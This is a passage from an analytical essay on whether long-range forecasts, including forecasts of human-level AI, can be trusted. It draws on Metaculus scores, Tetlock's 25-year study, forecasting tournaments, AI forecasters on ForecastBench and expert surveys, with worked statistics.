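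In the example above, only 10 of the 90 questions that stayed open for more than five years (11%) resolved yes, even though the 20% forecast was exactly right. Such a gap therefore doesn't show that people expect too much change in the long run. They may well do so, since most PredictionBook questions ask whether something new will happen, and it is easy to forget how rarely such things do.

### Scores by time before resolution

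Metaculus also has average scores for the community forecast at fixed times before resolution. These figures come from a snapshot with 1,710 resolved questions.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Number | AI questions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 1,710 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 1,463 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 777 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 334 | 0.254 | 13 |
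| 3 years | 0.133 | 57 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.278 | 8 | none | 0 |

Accuracy gets worse over the first year, as expected. The five-year score is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but it rests on only eight questions. If one question with a 20% forecast had resolved yes instead of no, the average would rise by 0.075. Each row also covers a different set of questions, since a question open for six months can't appear in the one-year row.

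Forecasts on AI questions look less accurate than forecasts on other questions at every range. A year ahead, the community's forecasts on 13 AI questions did about as well as always answering 50%. The platform's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, did much better on the same questions, scoring 0.107. Both methods combine the same people's forecasts, so such a large gap is a reason to be careful with both scores. At three years there is only one AI question, which can't show anything about AI forecasting in general.

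### Who chooses the questions

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that an organization will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analyzed the 743 predictions that staff had marked true or false by March 2022. He found no clear relationship between a prediction's accuracy and its time horizon.

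A decline in accuracy at longer range would be hard to see in these forecasts, though, because they weren't very accurate to begin with. Their mean Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for always saying 50%, which gives a skill score of about 0.13. The staff were fairly well calibrated below 90% but had poor discrimination, perhaps because they usually spent only seconds or minutes on a prediction.

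The data have other weaknesses. Only 13% of the predictions had a horizon of four or more years, and staff usually graded their own predictions. Of the 2,850 predictions on record, 1,448 were not yet due and another 57 had no end date.

Prieto suggests that grant staff may avoid long-range predictions that look hopeless but still make difficult short-range ones. He suggests that a similar selection effect may operate on forecasting platforms. On PredictionBook, people choose their own questions, and longer-range forecasts look more accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose organizers chose the questions, accuracy fell at longer range. Metaculus is between the two because members write most of the questions but everyone can answer them. Its accuracy also falls at longer range, but less than the tournament's did.

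This would matter for AI, since people ask when AGI will arrive because the answer is important, not because it seems easy to predict. The good long-range scores on PredictionBook are therefore a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast AGI.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Forecasts over much longer horizons can be scored if someone asked good questions long ago. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked such questions in 1988 and 1997, as part of a larger project on political experts, and most of the answers became available in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how the forecasters did.

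Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, through secession or through a deal or war with a neighbor. Each question had deadlines 5, 10 and 25 years away.

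The researchers compared specialists with well-educated generalists. They counted four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 as specialists in border conflicts. The baseline in the next table is the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the true base rate for that period. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known those rates in advance.

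| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Baseline Brier score | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecasters' scores get worse at longer range, but so do the baseline's, because more countries change over 25 years than over five. Skill scores account for this by measuring forecasters against the baseline. Between 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists' skill falls from about 0.67 to 0.50, and the border specialists' from about 0.36 to 0.12. These figures are rough because the published Brier scores have only two decimal places. Both groups still beat the baseline at 25 years, though the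 border specialists do so only narrowly.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, adds a measure called AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve shows how many events someone would catch, and how many false alarms they would get, by acting whenever a forecast reaches a given threshold. For example, acting whenever a nuclear specialist gave an event at least a 30% chance within five years would have caught 82% of the events, with false alarms on 4% of the non-events. A lower threshold catches more events but gives more false alarms.

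The area under this curve has a simpler meaning. Pick one event that happened and one that didn't, at random. AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gave 70% and 40% to two events that happened, and 50%, 10% and 0% to three that didn't. That makes six pairs. The 70% beats all three non-events and the 40% beats two of them, so

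AUC = 5/6 = 0.83

Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUC ignores calibration completely, so cutting every probability in half would leave it unchanged.

| | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists were almost as good at telling likely from unlikely cases over 25 years as over five. Over 25 years, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average probabilities of 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from the generalists. Specialists in border conflicts had no such advantage over generalists.

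These results are impressive, but the nuclear ones depend on very few events. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers in the period: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The five-year figure depends on Pakistan alone, because India was not among the 1997 questions and none of the 1988 candidates had declared itself by 1993. With so few events, different outcomes could have changed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues checked some alternatives and found that the specialists would still have led if Iran had gone nuclear too, and even if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed it, though by a smaller margin.

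The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of ten percentage points. They gave 0% in 65% of their answers. That does little harm to the Brier scores, but the researchers had to count every 0% as 1% to keep the logarithmic scores finite.

If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25, from the formula 1 − 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of five-year periods. On average, people's longer-range forecasts differed from the constant-risk figure by 8 percentage points. People who started at 10% or more mostly raised their numbers too little, perhaps because they stuck too closely to their first answer or because they expected the risk to fall.

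### Why slow-moving questions may not stand for AI

To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose subjects that rarely change. They required each subject to have a base rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years. They admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right on 88% of the nuclear questions after 25 years.

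AI forecasters have no such safe default, because AI capabilities change from year to year and AGI has no base rate. The nuclear forecasters also knew what building a bomb required, since the bomb had existed for more than 40 years, and specialists could follow which governments had weapons programs. AGI forecasters have to guess both what the technology will require and who will build it.

Treisman, one of the commentators, proposed that long-range forecasting works best where causes are regular, and that expertise helps most when those causes are not obvious to everyone but are still regular enough for experts to use. Tetlock and colleagues find this convincing, and it fits their results, since a state needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. Parts of AI may resemble the nuclear case. For example, the growth of computing power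 depends on factories and power plants that take years to build. But the date of AGI depends on how much computing power and research it needs, and experts disagree widely about both.

The study is good evidence that some forecasts still have value more than a few years ahead, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular forecast of AGI in 2050.

### Technology forecasts and the size of the target

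Studies of technology forecasts are closer to the subject, but their results differ sharply. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, report that a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. Kott and Perconti's own assessment of forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead found an average accuracy of 76%. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two studies define success.

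Fye and colleagues looked at forecasts that gave a year for an event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year, so the allowed error grows with the horizon.

| Horizon | Allowed error | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | ±0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | ±1.5 years | 3 years |
| 10 years | ±3 years | 6 years |
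| 20 years | ±6 years | 12 years |

Under this rule, a forecast made in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2050 would count as correct if AGI came between about 2043 and 2057. Musk's August 2026 forecast, if read as a date 16 months away, would have a margin of less than five months on either side.

A tolerance that scales with the horizon is reasonable if we expect errors to grow as forecasts look further ahead. The long-range forecasts did worse despite this wider window, which makes the 14% more striking. With a fixed tolerance of, say, two years, their window would have been narrower and the drop would probably have been steeper. The study excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% is weak evidence about accuracy at a horizon like the expert panel's.

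Kott and Perconti judged forecasts by a much more generous rule. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works written between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel. A typical statement was that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, giving partial credit for partial success. A forecast counted as fully true if any technologically developed country had a tested working system by 2020, or if the system was for sale or in experimental use.

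That rule does not penalize predictions for being far too late or too cautious. Suppose a 1996 article predicted a weapon for 2020 and the weapon appeared in 2005. The Army scientists would mark the prediction as true. The same prediction would fail under the 30% rule, because its window starts in late 2012.

Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. When a source wrote that a technology might be possible by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to a statement that the technology would be available. This makes the forecast easier to grade but removes the forecaster's view of the odds. They also dropped statements too vague to assess, which may have raised the average if vague forecasts tend to be worse.

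The result for the same 81 statements depends on how they are counted. The average grade is 76%. Counting every statement that was at least half true as correct gives 81%, and counting every statement that pointed to a direction researchers still found promising gives 89%. None of these figures has a baseline. We don't know how many of the 81 statements a well-informed officer in the 1990s would have thought obvious, perhaps because prototypes already existed. The study also leaves out the important technologies that none of the five authors predicted.

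The most interesting result is the difference between types of technology, because the same people graded both types under the same rule. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 87% accuracy, against 65% for forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti point to a similar pattern in a 2002 study by Albright of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. In that study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to a long, steady trend of falling costs and growing power in computing, which was already under way and which forecasters could extend.

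This is modestly encouraging for AI forecasts that extend a steady trend, such as the cost of a given amount of computation. It helps less with forecasting AGI, because a forecaster can be right about the trend and still not know where along it AGI will arrive.

### Why old forecasts are so hard to learn from

In its review of long-range forecasting, Open Philanthropy found no study that covered many varied forecasts over at least ten years and avoided the usual problems. It also hired the team behind the 38% and 14% figures to grade a new set of forecasts, aiming for at least 400, but found those results hard to learn from too.

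Old forecasting exercises have problems besides vague wording and missing probabilities. In many, nobody planned to check the forecasts, and apparently nobody involved in some of the most prominent exercises ever graded them. Forecasters who don't expect to be graded have little reason to care about accuracy and may prefer to be interesting. Few exercises had several people or methods answer the same questions, so it is often impossible to tell whether a good result came from skill or from easy questions. Forecasters also usually chose their own methods, so a method that did better may have attracted better forecasters.

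In his review, Luke Muehlhauser called Tetlock's project the closest thing to a good test and noted that most of its 25-year forecasts would resolve by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues credit him with pushing them to write the study behind the results above. It avoids several of the usual problems because the forecasters gave probabilities in 1988 and 1997, and the questions had deadlines and mostly clear criteria.

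AI forecasters can do the same now with little effort by recording a simple baseline alongside their own probability, such as the forecast of a group of educated non-specialists or an extrapolation of a current trend. Without such a record, it will be hard in 2050 to work out how difficult a question looked in 2026.

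## Can short-range accuracy vouch for long-range forecasts?

Researchers can avoid waiting decades for results by testing forecasters on questions that resolve within a few years, then giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters' predictions on distant questions. This works only if short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 partly to find out whether it does, and the first questions have now resolved.

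### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They gave probabilities for disasters by 2100 and answered questions with much earlier deadlines, so that the institute could compare their accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, describes the aim as keeping people accountable for short-term accuracy while looking for better ways to settle long-term debates.

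*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions online with each other, and experts did the same among themselves. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and new forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

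The debates changed few minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

The experts may not be typical of their fields. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had also attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common.

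### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

A promise to pay in 2100 gives people little reason to think hard today. Reciprocal scoring tries to solve this by rewarding people for how closely they predict other skilled forecasters' answers, so the organizers can pay as soon as all the answers are in. If you expect the others to be careful and well informed, your best guess at their answer is your own best estimate of the truth, so you have a reason to work that out.

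Participants in the tournament predicted each other's forecasts. The institute calls skill at this "intersubjective accuracy", and it tested bonuses for people who showed it and also wrote persuasive arguments.

A good intersubjective score shows that someone knows what the group thinks, but the group can be wrong. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Suppose a participant privately thought the chance was 40% but knew her peers would disagree. Under reciprocal scoring, her best answer would have been about 2%, which would have earned her nearly the full reward even though she believed it was far too low.

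This makes one of the tournament's findings hard to interpret. Participants who were best at predicting other people's views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They may have been better informed, or they may simply have held views close to the group's median. People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone near the median will tend to predict it well. In that case, the finding would only reflect where the median was.

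The institute also lets panelists act as resolvers in its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2050 median for AGI. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and has panelists predict what share of the panel will pick each description when the time comes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance. But a share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would pick "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody would. The mean of her forecast for the "rapid" share is 30%, but the median is 0%, and the question doesn't make clear which to give.

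### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

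Neither group did well on AI. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
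| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They actually removed 0.01 million. So the groups' underestimates of AI progress don't come from a general habit of underestimating new technology.

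Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend algorithm. We can infer little about AI from the algorithms' good results, because a no-change forecast would have missed all four results in the table.

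The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

At least for AI, some examples point the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. This shows that people with high estimates of AI risk can forecast the next year well, but not that their risk estimates are right, since those also depend on whether advanced AI would be dangerous and whether people could control it.

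### How much 38 questions can tell us

A correlation near zero could mean that short-range skill has no connection with views on long-run risk, or that the questions measured skill too poorly to reveal one. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish forecasters reliably, and the tournament had 38.

Luck in the scores pushes the measured correlation toward zero:

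measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. The measured correlation would be 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so a moderate real correlation could be hard to detect.

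The 38 questions also contain less information than their number suggests, because some of them move together. Suppose the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, and each score has a variance of σ². The variance of the average score over n questions is

σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent questions, the term in brackets is 1. The effective number of questions is the number of independent ones that would give an equally reliable average:

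effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 38 questions and a correlation of 0.2,

38 / (1 + 37 × 0.2) = 38 / 8.4 ≈ 4.5

| Correlation between questions | Effective number, 38 questions | Effective number, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, but adding questions on a different subject can raise it substantially. If the 38 questions split into two unrelated subjects of 19 each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each subject, the effective number rises to about 8.3. The tournament's questions covered bioweapons, energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so 4.5 is probably too low for the whole set. The correlation of 0.2 is only illustrative, and may well be too low for the AI questions alone.

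For each of the four AI results above, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between about 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models caused much of the progress on all four. If they amount to a single event, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3 to 1.

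Correlated questions can also reward overconfidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about American politics in 2025 that all depend on who wins the 2024 election. The same problem affects questions about AI. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that 90% of a set of predicted events happen if it is fast but only 10% if it is slow.

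| Forecast for every event | Brier score if progress is fast | Brier score if it is slow | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The honest forecast of 50% has the better expected score, but half the time the overconfident forecaster wins easily, even with hundreds of questions. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one big event can't decide every test.

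Even a perfect measure of skill might not settle the dispute over long-run risk. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes the tournament report's finding that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two camps give an event the same probability, the result can't favor either camp. Short-range questions are useful only if the camps disagree on them. For example, the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave that a 1% chance while experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

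### The panel's forecasts for 2026

LEAP gives the forecasters a second test on AI. The institute launched it in June 2025 with 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public. Participants answer new questions every month, and several of their forecasts for 2026 can already be compared with results.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is also a panelist, concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did somewhat better. He found AI company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

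The next table combines his figures with those from the institute. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research organization METR measures the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. A task's length is how long a human expert needs to complete it.

| Measure | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
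| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts), 50% (public) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI revenue | $100 billion by July 2026 |

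The FrontierMath forecasts were the furthest off. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model scored 40.3% on the benchmark's first three tiers, the same tiers the panel was asked about. That was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, and he was more optimistic than most panelists. By September 2026 the best score had passed the median expert's forecast for 2030.

The time-horizon forecasts were less wrong than they first appear. Panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave them a starting value of 1.5 hours. METR's update of 8 May doubled that value. The institute reported that the new value was just above the public's forecast for the end of the year but still below the experts' 3.4 hours. Even so, the experts' forecast allowed for hardly any further progress in the more than seven months remaining.

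The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro needs more care because two different results are in circulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast on the hard problems of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. That score is for the problem set from the third quarter of 2025, and a note under the post gives it as 5 of 15 problems, so each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points.

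Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, compared with his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026, but doesn't name the problem set. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, also reports 53%, as the best model's score on medium problems. Every model scored zero on the hard problems. Todd's number could come from that paper, or from a later set of hard problems, since 8 out of 15 is also 53%. Until the source is clear, 33% is the safer figure to compare with the forecasts. It is still more than twice the experts' 14%, and the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

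Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own forecasts, so his article is weaker evidence than a full scoring of the panel. His revenue forecast may prove too high. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The underestimates are mainly about what AI systems can do and how much money they earn. A forecaster could correct those and still be wrong about how fast the wider economy will change.

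### One surprise or the wrong method

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for these misses. The first, which some experts hold, is that nothing is wrong with the forecasters, since even well-calibrated forecasters miss sometimes. Because AI capabilities rise together, the misses between 2022 and 2026 may be one large surprise that affected many questions. On this view, future errors should fall in both directions.

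Others think that good forecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly for the case at hand, doesn't suit AI. In most fields this method beats reasoning from a big idea. But in AI, reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (models improve regularly as developers use more computing power and data) may have worked better. If so, forecasters who keep using base rates will keep underestimating AI progress.

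Todd's account of his own mistakes gives some support to the second explanation. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% could be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both habits at the end of 2025.

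The LEAP forecasts are further evidence that the method is at fault, because panelists made them after the 2022 forecasts had begun to look too low. But the two sets of misses aren't independent, since both reflect the same run of progress. Alexander's blog mentions another miss from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, although checking the proof could take years.

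Forecasts from new periods could help decide between the explanations. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of beating the forecasts in each new period if the earlier underestimates came from a single surprise, and a 90% chance if they came from a faulty method. One more period of underestimates would then favor the faulty method by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to 1, and it would take four in a row to reach about 10 to 1. One period of overestimates would favor the single surprise by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 to 1.

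### Testing forecasts for consistency

Some errors are visible before any question resolves, because a person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and, when asked another way, an 80% chance that it doesn't. The two add up to 120% instead of 100%. Subtracting ten percentage points from each gives 30% and 70%, which improves the total Brier score whether or not AGI arrives by 2040.

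| | AGI by 2040 | No AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, 40% and 80% | 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00 | 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20 |
| Corrected forecasts, 30% and 70% | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 |

Other checks work the same way. Extending a deadline can't make an event less likely to happen by then, and two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with the overall forecast. If someone gives a 50% chance that AI research speeds up sharply, and a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 if it does and 20% if it doesn't, their overall probability of AGI by 2040 must be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%.

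A related check is to compare the growth rates implied by short-range and long-range forecasts, which can reveal assumptions that people may not know they are making. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. In the same survey, the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies a doubling only every 39 months between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. For the superforecasters, who expected eight hours by 2028, the figure is about 20 months. These forecasts don't violate the rules of probability, and group medians can look odd even when each person's answers make sense. But anyone could have asked the panelists in May 2026 why they expected such a sharp slowdown.

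Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast accurate. For example, someone who gives every kind of AI progress a 0% chance is consistent. The tests help find forecasts that need more work, including forecasts for 2100, but they can't show which of two consistent views is right.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts, and they might seem a good way to get better long-range ones. The main evidence on their accuracy comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a test with automatically generated questions about future events. Some questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

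The systems have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. LEAP panelists' median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Parity falls short of beating that score, but it came before all three dates.

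The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the institute acknowledges. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment to account for newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professional forecasters still beat the best bots on Metaculus questions that resolved between January and May 2026.

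AI systems may also be copying people's forecasts. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices supplied with the questions. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, compares 527 ForecastBench entries with those prices and finds 437 significantly less accurate than the price and none clearly more accurate. A question about 2050 may have no good market price to copy.

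All these results are for short horizons. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters, so it can earn a high rank by forecasting events only weeks away. The 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders covered only human forecasters. To test an AI system at long range without waiting, researchers could remove everything it knows about recent decades and then have it forecast what happened in them. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment.

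That experiment would be hard to run without giving away answers. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, a connection the date only gained in 2021. The choice of questions can also give away answers. If a tester in 2025 scores a forecast on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026. A test covering 25 years would have to exclude every such clue from the whole period.

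AI forecasters also seem to have trouble with the reasoning that long-range questions need. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that when a system is asked to adopt the view that AGI will come soon, it just raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out what would follow. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Paleka and colleagues, citing earlier tests, describe language models as not very consistent. But an AI system can answer hundreds of related questions without getting tired, so researchers can check its forecasts for 2050 against each other far more thoroughly than a person's.

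## How definition and wording move the date of human-level AI

Consistency checks that catch errors in one person's forecasts also work on groups, and the best-known surveys of AI researchers fail one such check by more than half a century. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. In the latest edition, the researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation.

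Metaculus's two AGI questions list the exact tests a system has to pass, which removes much of the ambiguity but creates other problems as the tests get older.

### Two outcomes that should have the same date

The survey's first outcome is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second outcome is full automation of labor, the point when machines can do the same for every occupation.

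An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task (HLMI) can also do every occupation (full automation). Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the wording of the two questions as logically equivalent, yet the surveyed researchers gave full automation a much later date every time.

| Survey year | Respondents | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
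|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | not given | 2042 | not given | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three editions come from Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Those for the fourth, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. (It gives 2059 instead of 2060 for 2022.)

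Differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey assigns questions at random, so the groups who see each question should have similar views. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, but they think differences in definition and wording explain part of it.

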